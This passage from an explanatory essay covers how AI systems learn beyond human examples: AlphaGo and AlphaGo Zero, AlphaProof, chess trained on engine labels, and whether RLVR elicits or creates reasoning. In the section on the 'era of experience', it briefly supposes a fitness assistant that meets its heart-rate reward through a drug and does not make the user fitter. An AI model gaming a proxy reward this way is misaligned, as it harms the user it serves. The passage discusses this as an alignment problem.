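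Written explanations helped too. In one experiment, the rewarded object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards couldn't show which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when the three features no longer occurred together, and explanations mentioning colour or texture had the matching effect. The researchers then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond next-token prediction. Given four worked examples in its prompt, it could experiment to find the relevant feature, even if that feature had never been the relevant one in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

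Lampinen and colleagues argue that much human text is a record of interventions. A scientific paper describes what the researchers changed and what happened, and a debugging thread does the same for a program. Someone who only reads about an experiment still gets evidence of causation, not just correlation.

The artificial worlds had only five things to vary, far fewer than a laboratory has, and the expert's experiments always revealed everything the network needed. The network also had to act during the test, because the training data couldn't show what caused what in a new world. Lampinen and colleagues expect systems with interactive training to learn more robust strategies.

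### Text, mathematics and the physical world

Compounding error affects long pieces of writing as well as long drives. Ross and colleagues cite an example from sequence prediction, in which a learner sees the correct previous output during training but must rely on its own outputs in the test. With an error rate of ε = 0.01 over T = 100 steps, their formula gives about 29 mistakes. A model that tracks whether a running count is odd or even would make about this many, since one slip makes every later answer wrong until another slip cancels it. In a proof of 100 steps, the same error rate would leave only 37 per cent of attempts without a mistake. However, a model can easily cross out a bad line, which makes mistakes in writing easier to undo than a robot's spilled tomatoes. Published proofs rarely show how to make such repairs because authors leave out their false starts, but practice with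 a verifier can provide examples.

Confusions like the one with the brake light are mainly a danger for systems that act on a stream of sensor readings. A well-posed mathematics problem states everything that determines its answer, so the model isn't missing information that the expert had. It can still imitate how experts write without knowing what they knew. For example, authors write "it is easy to check that" after checking a claim, but a model can write the same words without checking, then build on the claim. The danger is greater in ordinary text than in mathematics, because writers constantly rely on things they have seen and the model hasn't.

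Mathematics and the physical world differ most in what the human record leaves out. A proof checker can test a step that no mathematician has written down, so a model can learn from its own attempts, much as a Go program learns by playing against itself. Filling gaps in the mathematical record therefore mostly takes search rather than new facts, although researchers disagree about how far practice can take a model beyond the solutions it would have generated without it. In medicine, no checker can determine what an untested dose will do, so the missing results have to come from patients.

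## What happened when systems learned without human examples?

Go is a good test of what practice adds to learning from human games, because a program can learn it entirely from people or entirely by playing against itself. DeepMind trained programs both ways. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. With about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns per game, no computer can search every line of play.

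### Starting from human games

DeepMind began training AlphaGo, its first strong Go program, with behavioural cloning. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict the human move in 29.4 million positions from 160,000 online games between strong players. In positions left out of training, the network's first choice matched the player's move 57.0 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier result from another group.

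A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This stage took a day, compared with about three weeks for the imitation stage. Afterwards, the copy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original, with neither network searching ahead.

The human games were also too few to train a network to judge who is winning. Positions from the same game look alike and share one result, so the network memorised the games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers then had the program generate 30 million positions, each from a different game it played against itself. Training on these positions gave an error of 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on new positions.

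AlphaGo searches among candidate moves suggested by a network, and this search worked better with the network trained to imitate human players than with the stronger one trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because people consider a varied range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in 2016.

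### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

For AlphaGo Zero, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), left out the human games. The program started with random parameters and the rules, and repeated this loop:

1. The network takes a position s and outputs a probability P for each move, along with an estimate v of who will win.
2. A tree search tries 1,600 continuations. At each step it follows the move a with the highest value of

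   Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average of the network's estimates for positions reached through that move, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, ΣN is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. The search therefore starts with moves to which the network gives high probabilities, then shifts towards those that turn out well. The share of visits each move received gives an improved set of probabilities, π, which the program uses to choose its move. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log P, plus a small penalty on large parameters. The new network replaces the current best one if it wins more than 55 per cent of 400 games against it.

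Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60 per cent and move B 10 per cent. The search finds a strong reply to A, so it uses 1,200 of its 1,600 tries on B and 300 on A. Training then pushes the network towards 75 per cent for B and 19 per cent for A. Next time, the network ranks B first from the start, and the search can look further ahead.

The second term in the training formula is cross-entropy, the same loss as in behavioural cloning. So AlphaGo Zero's network also learns by imitation, but it imitates a search that plays better than the network does alone. Improving the network also improves the search, so the network always has better play to imitate.

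### The same network, trained both ways

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. This score overstates the benefit of dropping human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Two design changes each added about 600 rating points, on a scale where a player with a 200-point lead wins 75 per cent of games.

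For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on human games from the online server. They tested both networks on professional games that neither had trained on:

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 |

When both used search, the human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours and ended up much stronger. The self-taught player was worse at predicting professionals' moves even though it played better. This is possible because the best move counts as a wrong prediction whenever the professional played something else. According to one sentence in the paper, the human-trained network was better at predicting winners, but the paper's table shows the reverse.

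The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of where the data came from, because the human games were played by amateurs and there were far fewer of them. At 150 moves per game, the 4.9 million self-play games contain roughly 700 million positions, compared with 29 million in the collection of human games used for the first AlphaGo. A larger archive of better human games would presumably have narrowed the gap, but it would still contain no games by players stronger than the best humans.

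A program that starts by learning from human games can still exceed human strength if it then trains by playing itself. AlphaGo Master used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but began by imitating people, and it beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11. But Master also used hand-designed inputs, so we can't tell from the score whether starting with human games held it back.

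Much of this strength depends on search during play. The larger AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search, but its network alone was rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later favored variations that professionals had not known. These new variations meet the strictest standard of exceeding people, since players had studied these corners for centuries. AlphaGo Zero didn't learn "ladders" until late in training, though human beginners learn these long capturing sequences early.

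### Offline chess with stronger labels

A network that can learn by copying its own search should also be able to learn from a record of another program's search. The 2024 study *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* tested this in chess. Researchers at Google DeepMind took the positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion labels, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years to compute. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. During play, the network chose the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without looking ahead.

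The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. The chess models that copied players rated up to 1500 had reached only about 1500. Memory can't explain the difference, since games soon reach new positions. The researchers also ran a tournament between programs, on a separate rating scale:

| Program | Source of training data | Search during play | Rating |
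|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, network only | Self-play | No | 1992 |
| The 270-million-parameter network | Stockfish's estimates | No | 2299 |
| Leela Chess Zero, network only | Self-play | No | 2418 |
| AlphaZero | Self-play | Yes | 2470 |
| Stockfish, as used for the labels | Earlier Stockfish's estimates | Yes | 2711 |

AlphaZero is a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on it. Without search, the network trained offline did better than AlphaZero's and a little worse than Leela's. These networks differ in size and design, so the ranking is weak evidence of which kind of training is better. But it shows that supervised learning on a fixed dataset doesn't limit a network to human strength when the labels come from a much stronger player.

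The labels also contained more information than a record of human games, because the dataset scored about 29 moves per position instead of showing only the one played. In tests, a smaller network solved 83 per cent of puzzles when trained on all the scores, against 66 per cent when trained only on Stockfish's best move. Most of that advantage came from having more labels.

The network remained about 400 points below Stockfish, the engine it learned from, and the researchers say the method is unlikely to do much better than its source. It also got help from Stockfish when its five best moves all looked almost certain to win. It could then play the engine's choice, because otherwise it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. The limit on offline learning was therefore well above human level here, but it still depended on the source of the labels, Stockfish, which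 gets much of its strength from searching ahead.

### From games to proofs

AlphaProof applies AlphaGo Zero's method to mathematics, with the proof checker Lean in place of the rules of Go. A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats each tactic as a move. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search tries them out. AlphaProof loses one point for every tactic it uses, which favours short proofs.

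A beginner at Go can learn from random play because every game has a winner. Random tactics almost never finish a proof. If one tactic in a thousand helped at each of ten steps, a random attempt would succeed about once in 10³⁰ tries. AlphaProof therefore needed a human start:

- The network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
- It then imitated about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library.
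- For practice, a version of Google's Gemini language model translated about a million human-written problems into some 80 million formal statements.

During reinforcement learning, the system tried to prove or disprove these statements, and the network learned from the proofs Lean accepted. Many translations were wrong. The translator's first attempt was right for 60 per cent of a sample of 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils. But a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement, so Lean can still check a proof of it. People supplied most of the questions and the language for answering them, but the network produced most of the proofs it practised on.

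For hard problems, AlphaProof can also keep learning after it sees the question. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and the network practises on those. The table shows the share of past competition problems it solved, leaving geometry out of the IMO set. The Putnam is a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, and the computing is the average per problem on Google's AI chips:

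| Computing per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 chip-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 chip-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Practice on variants, 50 chip-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Practice on variants, 500 chip-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Among the other provers that Hubert and colleagues list, the best solved 5.3 per cent of the Putnam problems. AlphaProof's gains came from training as well as extra search. After its main training, it solved about 30 per cent of the IMO problems with only 300 search steps per problem, a level that earlier versions could not reach even with vastly more steps.

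At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. However, experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days. For questions that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed hundreds of candidate answers and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

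AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. On past IMO problems, it solved 20 per cent of those in combinatorics and 76 per cent of those in number theory. Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems use a fixed stock of concepts, whereas research mathematics often requires new ones.

### The case for an "era of experience"

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that a new generation of AI agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from experience. They argue that in fields such as mathematics, coding and science, developers have used up most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, or soon will. They add that human data can't contain new theorems or scientific breakthroughs, because these lie beyond what people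 currently understand. But an agent's own experience keeps growing and gets more useful as the agent improves.

The claim about breakthroughs is overstated for mathematics, where a network trained entirely offline found new Lyapunov functions. It is much more convincing for facts that nobody has measured, but feedback on those is slow and expensive. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games at about 19 per second. A plant breeder who tests 1,000 varieties a year would need 4,900 years to collect that many results, and a wet summer could distort any of them.

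Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from "grounded" rewards, which are based on measured consequences in the world, rather than from people's judgements of whether an action looks good. A person who rates a plan in advance can't reward a good idea if they don't see its value. People can also overrate ideas, as when reviewers' scores for AI-generated research ideas fell after researchers had tried them.

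But a measurement can be a poor stand-in for the goal. A fitness assistant might be rewarded when its user's resting heart rate falls, but a drug that slows the heart would earn the same reward without making the user fitter. In Go, the reward is for winning, which is also the goal. A commenter on *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to the essay, argues that systems like AlphaZero succeeded partly because games make it easy to set a reward that the learner can't exploit.

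In his reply, Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful future AI may have more in common with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, than with language models. But he strongly disagrees with Silver and Sutton's suggestion that they already know, at least in outline, how to make such systems follow instructions and care about human welfare.

Another critic also accepts the general direction but thinks the essay overemphasizes reward. *Experience Is More Than Reward* argues that an account built around reinforcement learning leaves out the great deal that people learn from each other through language. AlphaProof is a good example, because it needed human mathematics before it could earn any rewards.

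Both men have since started companies. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its AI chips, according to Adshead (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*. Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen in July to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*.

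Oak Lab, Sutton's new venture with Khurram Javed, is based on what the two founders call the "big world hypothesis". Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises this as the view that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it has learned. The founders also call synthetic data "a big mistake". If they are right, AlphaGo Zero is a poor guide to most fields, because the rules of Go gave it a perfect simulator in which it could play millions of games in three days. An agent without a perfect simulator has to learn from real events at the speed they happen.

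## Does reinforcement learning add reasoning that pretraining lacked?

AlphaGo Zero started from random play, so it learned everything it knew about strategy through practice. A language model starts reinforcement learning after training on a lot of human text, and it can already solve many of the problems it will practise on. If its scores then rise, reinforcement learning may have made it more reliable at things it could already do, which researchers call elicitation, or it may have given the model abilities it lacked, which they call creation.

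### How RLVR changes a model

Most of the experiments on this question use a form of RLVR called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It handles each problem in four steps:

1. The model writes a group of attempts, say eight.
2. A verifier, such as the answer checker in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives each attempt a reward r of 1 or 0.
3. Each attempt gets a weight, called its advantage: A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards).
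4. Training makes the tokens in attempts with positive advantages more probable, and the tokens in attempts with negative advantages less probable.

If two of the eight attempts are right, each of them gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. But if all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model gets no signal from that problem, however much it has left to learn about it. (The same happens when all eight are right.)

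Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out how often a group is useful. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

If a model makes eight attempts at a problem, the chance that they include both a success and a failure is 99 per cent for a problem it solves half the time, 8 per cent for one it solves 1 per cent of the time, and less than 0.1 per cent for one it solves once in 10,000 attempts. Developers often leave out problems the model seems unable to solve. For *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) kept only problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. They also left their smallest models out of the tests on graph problems,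 because those models never succeeded in 16 attempts.

### Measuring what a model can reach

To distinguish reasoning that reinforcement learning adds from reasoning the pretrained model already had, researchers compare the models on many attempts per problem as well as one. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If the attempts are independent and each is correct with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k.

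Take a base model that solves each of two problems 1 per cent of the time. Training raises its success rate on problem A to 60 per cent and lowers it on problem B to zero:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1% | 1% | 92% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one good answer. But with 256 attempts, the base model would probably solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only A.

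In practice, researchers draw a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k that include at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If one attempt in four is right, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50 per cent.

### Base models that catch up

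*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare base models with versions trained by RLVR. For mathematics, the base models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The trained versions did better when given one attempt. Given tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

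The researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 new ones:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
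| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, so much of the later improvement was probably memorisation. Pass@256 fell throughout. Five other training algorithms gave similar results to GRPO.

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. A trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On a set of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one the starting model had missed. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probabilities to solutions the trained model had written, though they checked this on only two problems. They conclude that current RLVR makes models better at finding solutions the base model could already produce.

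A result from Rahman and colleagues also suggests that reinforcement learning draws out ability the model already has. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on eight mathematics problems, and its average score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by about 30 points. A run with 2,048 problems did no better at the same training step. Eight problems can't contain much new mathematics, so the model must have already known most of what it needed. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, which had less mathematical pretraining, gained only about 11 points from eight problems.

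### Lucky answers and rare ones

Pass@k can overstate what a base model can do. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would get the right answer at least once on about 64 per cent of problems, or about 19 out of 30.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that a model could guess without working them out, then read the solutions to the hardest of the rest. The base model had solved seven of these. Six were clear enough to judge, and five of those had at least one sound solution. The trained model had solved six, four of them with a sound solution. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of the base model's successes, though the sample is very small.

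Judging soundness is also hard. One problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items, and the paper prints a base model's solution to it as an example of correct reasoning. The model sets up the right equation, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. As in Ben's homework, the two errors cancel, and the model reaches the correct answer, 73.

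Programming problems are a better test, because a program that passes a good set of unit tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, but the results conflict. Yue and colleagues found that the starting model catches up in programming, as it does in mathematics. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning stayed about 10 per cent ahead of its starting model at every k from 1 to 1,024 on the LiveCodeBench programming problems. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared a range of models and benchmarks and found that, overall, more problems were solved only by the starting model than only by the trained one.

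Pass@k can also understate what a model can solve. Cai and colleagues point out that a model can fail 256 times in a row on a problem it solves 1 per cent of the time. After 256 failures, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its success rate is below about 1.2 per cent. So when a problem moves from "unsolved" to "solved" at 256 attempts, the model's success rate may have risen from 0.5 to 2 per cent rather than from zero.

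### Training for longer

Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps and leave open whether much more training would change the result. ProRL, a method from NVIDIA, is the best-known attempt to find out. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), reasoning ability kept expanding with ProRL on some difficult programming tasks and on tasks unlike those in training, but plateaued on others. NVIDIA's follow-up, *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, reports that both pass@1 and pass@k kept improving over more than 3,000 steps across five domains in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

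*Scaling Up RL* (2025) gives more detail about Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, one model that had such prolonged training. It was trained on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and 96 kinds of logic puzzle. The starting model often made no real progress on the puzzles, and did badly even on simple arithmetic and algebra in the same collection. By contrast, base models have seen a great deal of competition mathematics. The survey suggests that many of the conflicting findings arise because the starting model already suits some tasks better than others. AlphaProof's gains from practising formal proofs also fit this pattern.

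The models in *AceReason-Nemotron* and *Scaling Up RL* had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning before reinforcement learning began, so they were not base models. Their results show that reinforcement learning can add to what a model already has, but not how much it could add to a model pretrained only on human text.

### Help with the problems no attempt solves

If a model gets no training signal from problems it never solves, one remedy is to get the first successes from another source. Cai and colleagues tried this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the model attempted each training problem up to 256 times to identify the problems at the edge of its ability. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these. The student model imitated those solutions before training with GRPO on problems chosen to suit its current level.

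Average pass@256 on AIME and MATH-500 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models had left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, counting each model's failures separately. Of these, 226 became solvable, while 38 problems that the starting models had solved became unsolved.

This is good evidence that training can move the boundary, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning moved it. The teacher's solutions may have supplied the missing methods, and the published comparison doesn't include a model trained on those solutions without reinforcement learning. Some of the starting scores are also oddly low. Qwen3-8B solved 23 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems and 12 per cent of the 2025 ones in 256 attempts, while the base version of that model solved 68 per cent of four years of AIME problems in another team's tests.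 Part of the gain may therefore come from fixing whatever held the starting models back, such as the format of their answers.

### A world with known rules

Nobody can list everything in a real model's pretraining data, so a method that looks new may already be in the data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoid this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by creating a small system of 20 symbols, each of which can expand into certain strings of other symbols. For example, b can expand into dff, and dff can contract back into b. They trained a network from scratch on chains of single expansions and contractions.

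In the main task, the network gets a long string made by repeatedly expanding one symbol, and has to contract it back to that symbol while writing at most 256 tokens. Only the easiest problems can be solved one step at a time within this limit. The reward depends only on the format and the final symbol, so the network can develop shortcuts, whether or not they are valid.

Before reinforcement learning, the network solved 10 of the 16 easiest test problems in 1,024 attempts and none of the 32 hardest. Afterwards, it could solve problems from the hardest groups within 16 attempts. The researchers knew all the rules, so they could tell that the network had learned to combine steps. If ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, it could write bae → a directly, although no such step appeared in its pretraining. Valid shortcuts like this started to increase after about 5,000 rounds of training and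 outnumbered single steps by about round 12,500.

This also shows how a model can learn to solve problems that at first give it no training signal. The training mix was 60 per cent easy problems, which the network could sometimes solve. The shortcuts it learned from those then let it solve the harder ones.

Pretraining also mattered. When the pretraining data rarely included several contractions in a row, the shortcuts never became common. Raising the total number of contractions without chaining them didn't help.

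Abdulsalam and colleagues then taught Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logical circuits one gate at a time, using made-up names for the gates. They tested it on four levels of circuits, 40 per level, that were too long to simplify this way within the token limit. The model rarely solved any of these in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits at the four levels, respectively, in 16 attempts, and used at least one valid shortcut every time. It also learned that "X or (Y xor Y)" is just X, since "Y xor Y" is always false, although no training problem required this.

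However, the token limit made these problems hard. With more tokens, the original models might have solved some of them one step at a time. So reinforcement learning added a shorter method, but not necessarily the ability to solve problems that the original models couldn't solve with any number of tokens.

### One token in twenty-five

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for where the improvement comes from. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. Then they had the base model write solutions, substituting the trained model's choice at the occasional points where the two models disagreed about the most probable next token.

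| How the solution was written | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Base model, forced to write "Wait" at set points | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Base model with the trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The trained model supplied only about 4 per cent of the tokens, but these recovered 90 per cent of the gain. "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered about a third of the gain by itself. The trained model also used "Wait", which reasoning models often write before checking a step, nearly six times per solution. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at points set by a fixed rule made its answers worse, so the benefit depends on where the word appears.

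The base model wrote nearly everything, but this is weaker support for elicitation than it looks, because a small number of changed tokens doesn't mean that the base model was close to finding the solution. In a typical solution, 4 per cent is about 250 tokens. The base model gave a different token a higher probability each time, so the probability that it would produce all 250 by itself is at most 1 in 2²⁵⁰. This isn't the probability of solving the problem, since many of the changes were harmless differences in wording and other routes may lead to the same answer.

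A simple theory of elicitation holds that RLVR just makes the base model's most probable solutions more probable, much as a low temperature does for single tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested this by sampling whole solutions from the base model in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. This raised the MATH-500 score from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent, compared with 84.4 per cent after reinforcement learning. The sampling method gave no consistent improvement on AIME.

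In a larger run with 256 attempts, the base model and the trained model each solved about 61 per cent of the AIME problems, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The mixture of the two solved 67.5 per cent, clearly more than the trained model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model had therefore learned useful choices, which didn't show in its own pass@256 because it had also become less varied. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the base model could never have found the same solutions.

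### Possible in principle, reachable in practice

A base model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so in one sense it can already produce any solution that fits within its length limit. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) therefore define ability as what a model can produce with a limited budget of sampling and search. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviour within that range more likely, and creation if it extends the range.

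Their argument uses a formula from physics, where systems settle into states that balance low energy against disorder. Many training methods maximise reward minus a penalty, β, for moving away from the base model. If p₀(y) is the base model's probability of writing solution y, and R(y) is its reward, the best possible result of this training is

q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.1, a reward of 1 multiplies the odds of a solution by about 22,000. If the base model finds a correct solution once in 1,000 attempts, the trained model finds one 96 per cent of the time. The jump looks like a new ability, but anyone who had sampled the base model a few thousand times would have found it already.

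Suppose a solution needs 20 unusual decisions, and the base model makes each of them one time in ten, so the whole solution has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. A computer that checked a million attempts per second would need about 3 million years to find it. Multiplying its odds by 22,000 makes no practical difference. Li and Liu describe such solutions as lying behind a barrier. To reach them, training has to change how the model generates its attempts, for example with a search that saves promising partial solutions, rewards for useful intermediate steps, or tools that bring in new information. Reinforcement learning can be part of such a system, but they argue that a reward alone isn't enough.

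The formula assumes a penalty for moving away from the base model, but some training runs, including several by Yue and colleagues, have no such penalty. It also treats each problem separately, while a network uses the same parameters for all of them. In the world of 20 symbols, practice on easy problems changed what the network could do on hard ones, with no reward for intermediate steps and no outside help. A solution that is out of reach when training starts can therefore become common before it ends.

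Under Li and Liu's definition, the answer also depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a company with a data centre could get that solution from it, but a student with a laptop could not. Calling training "creation" therefore means little unless the researchers also say how many attempts they allowed.

### Who wrote the solutions?

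Supervised learning uses the same loss function whoever wrote the solutions. Li and Liu list human answers, attempts that passed a verifier, solutions found by search and the output of stronger models as possible sources. Supervised learning therefore need not mean copying humans, although people often describe it that way and describe reinforcement learning as discovery. Comparing a model trained on human answers with one trained by reinforcement learning changes both the training method and the source of the solutions.

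*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME, while a model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47.0. The imitated solutions came from R1, a larger model that had itself learned through reinforcement learning, so the gap does not show that imitation works better than reinforcement learning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) puts the number of these examples at about 800,000 for the Qwen-based models trained this way.

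Yue and colleagues found a similar contrast with a 7-billion-parameter model. Training it to imitate R1 raised its pass@k well above the base model's at every k they tested, which RLVR didn't do. In their experiments, supervised learning, but not reinforcement learning, extended the range of problems the model could solve. The model's new methods came from R1, though, so the result doesn't show where R1 got them.

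A fairer comparison gives both methods the same problems and the same verifier. Abdulsalam and colleagues did this in their world of 20 symbols with rejection fine-tuning, in which a network learns to imitate only its own successful attempts. It improved faster than reinforcement learning at first, then stopped improving while reinforcement learning continued. A successful attempt can include a harmless invalid step, and imitation copies that step too. GRPO also learns from failures, so if the same invalid step is more common in failed attempts, training makes it less likely. Rejection fine-tuning produced many more invalid shortcuts, even though it used no human solutions and had the same final-answer check.

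The starting models can also make the comparison less clear. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) notes that the base model behind MiMo-7B-RL was pretrained on a large amount of synthetic reasoning from a more advanced reasoning model. If that more advanced model was trained with reinforcement learning, as most reasoning models are, some of what MiMo's base model could do before its own reinforcement learning came from another model's reinforcement learning rather than from people.

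## What do the mathematical discoveries of 2026 show?

If a model solves a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades, it almost certainly didn't copy the solution from its training data. In 2026, systems from OpenAI and Anthropic solved many such problems. These results meet the strictest standard of exceeding people, because they answer questions that people cared about and had failed to answer. It is harder to tell how much human text, further training and search each contributed, since the companies have published little about how they built the systems.

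### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a plane. In a square grid with spacing 1, each inner point has four neighbours at that distance, which makes about 2n pairs. A grid with spacing 1/√65 has about 8n pairs, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², which gives each inner point 16 neighbours at distance 1. Replacing 65 with numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways gives even more pairs, but the gain grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than these grids, so that for any fixed δ above 0, the number of pairs is below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

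An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the model found infinitely many arrangements with n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ.

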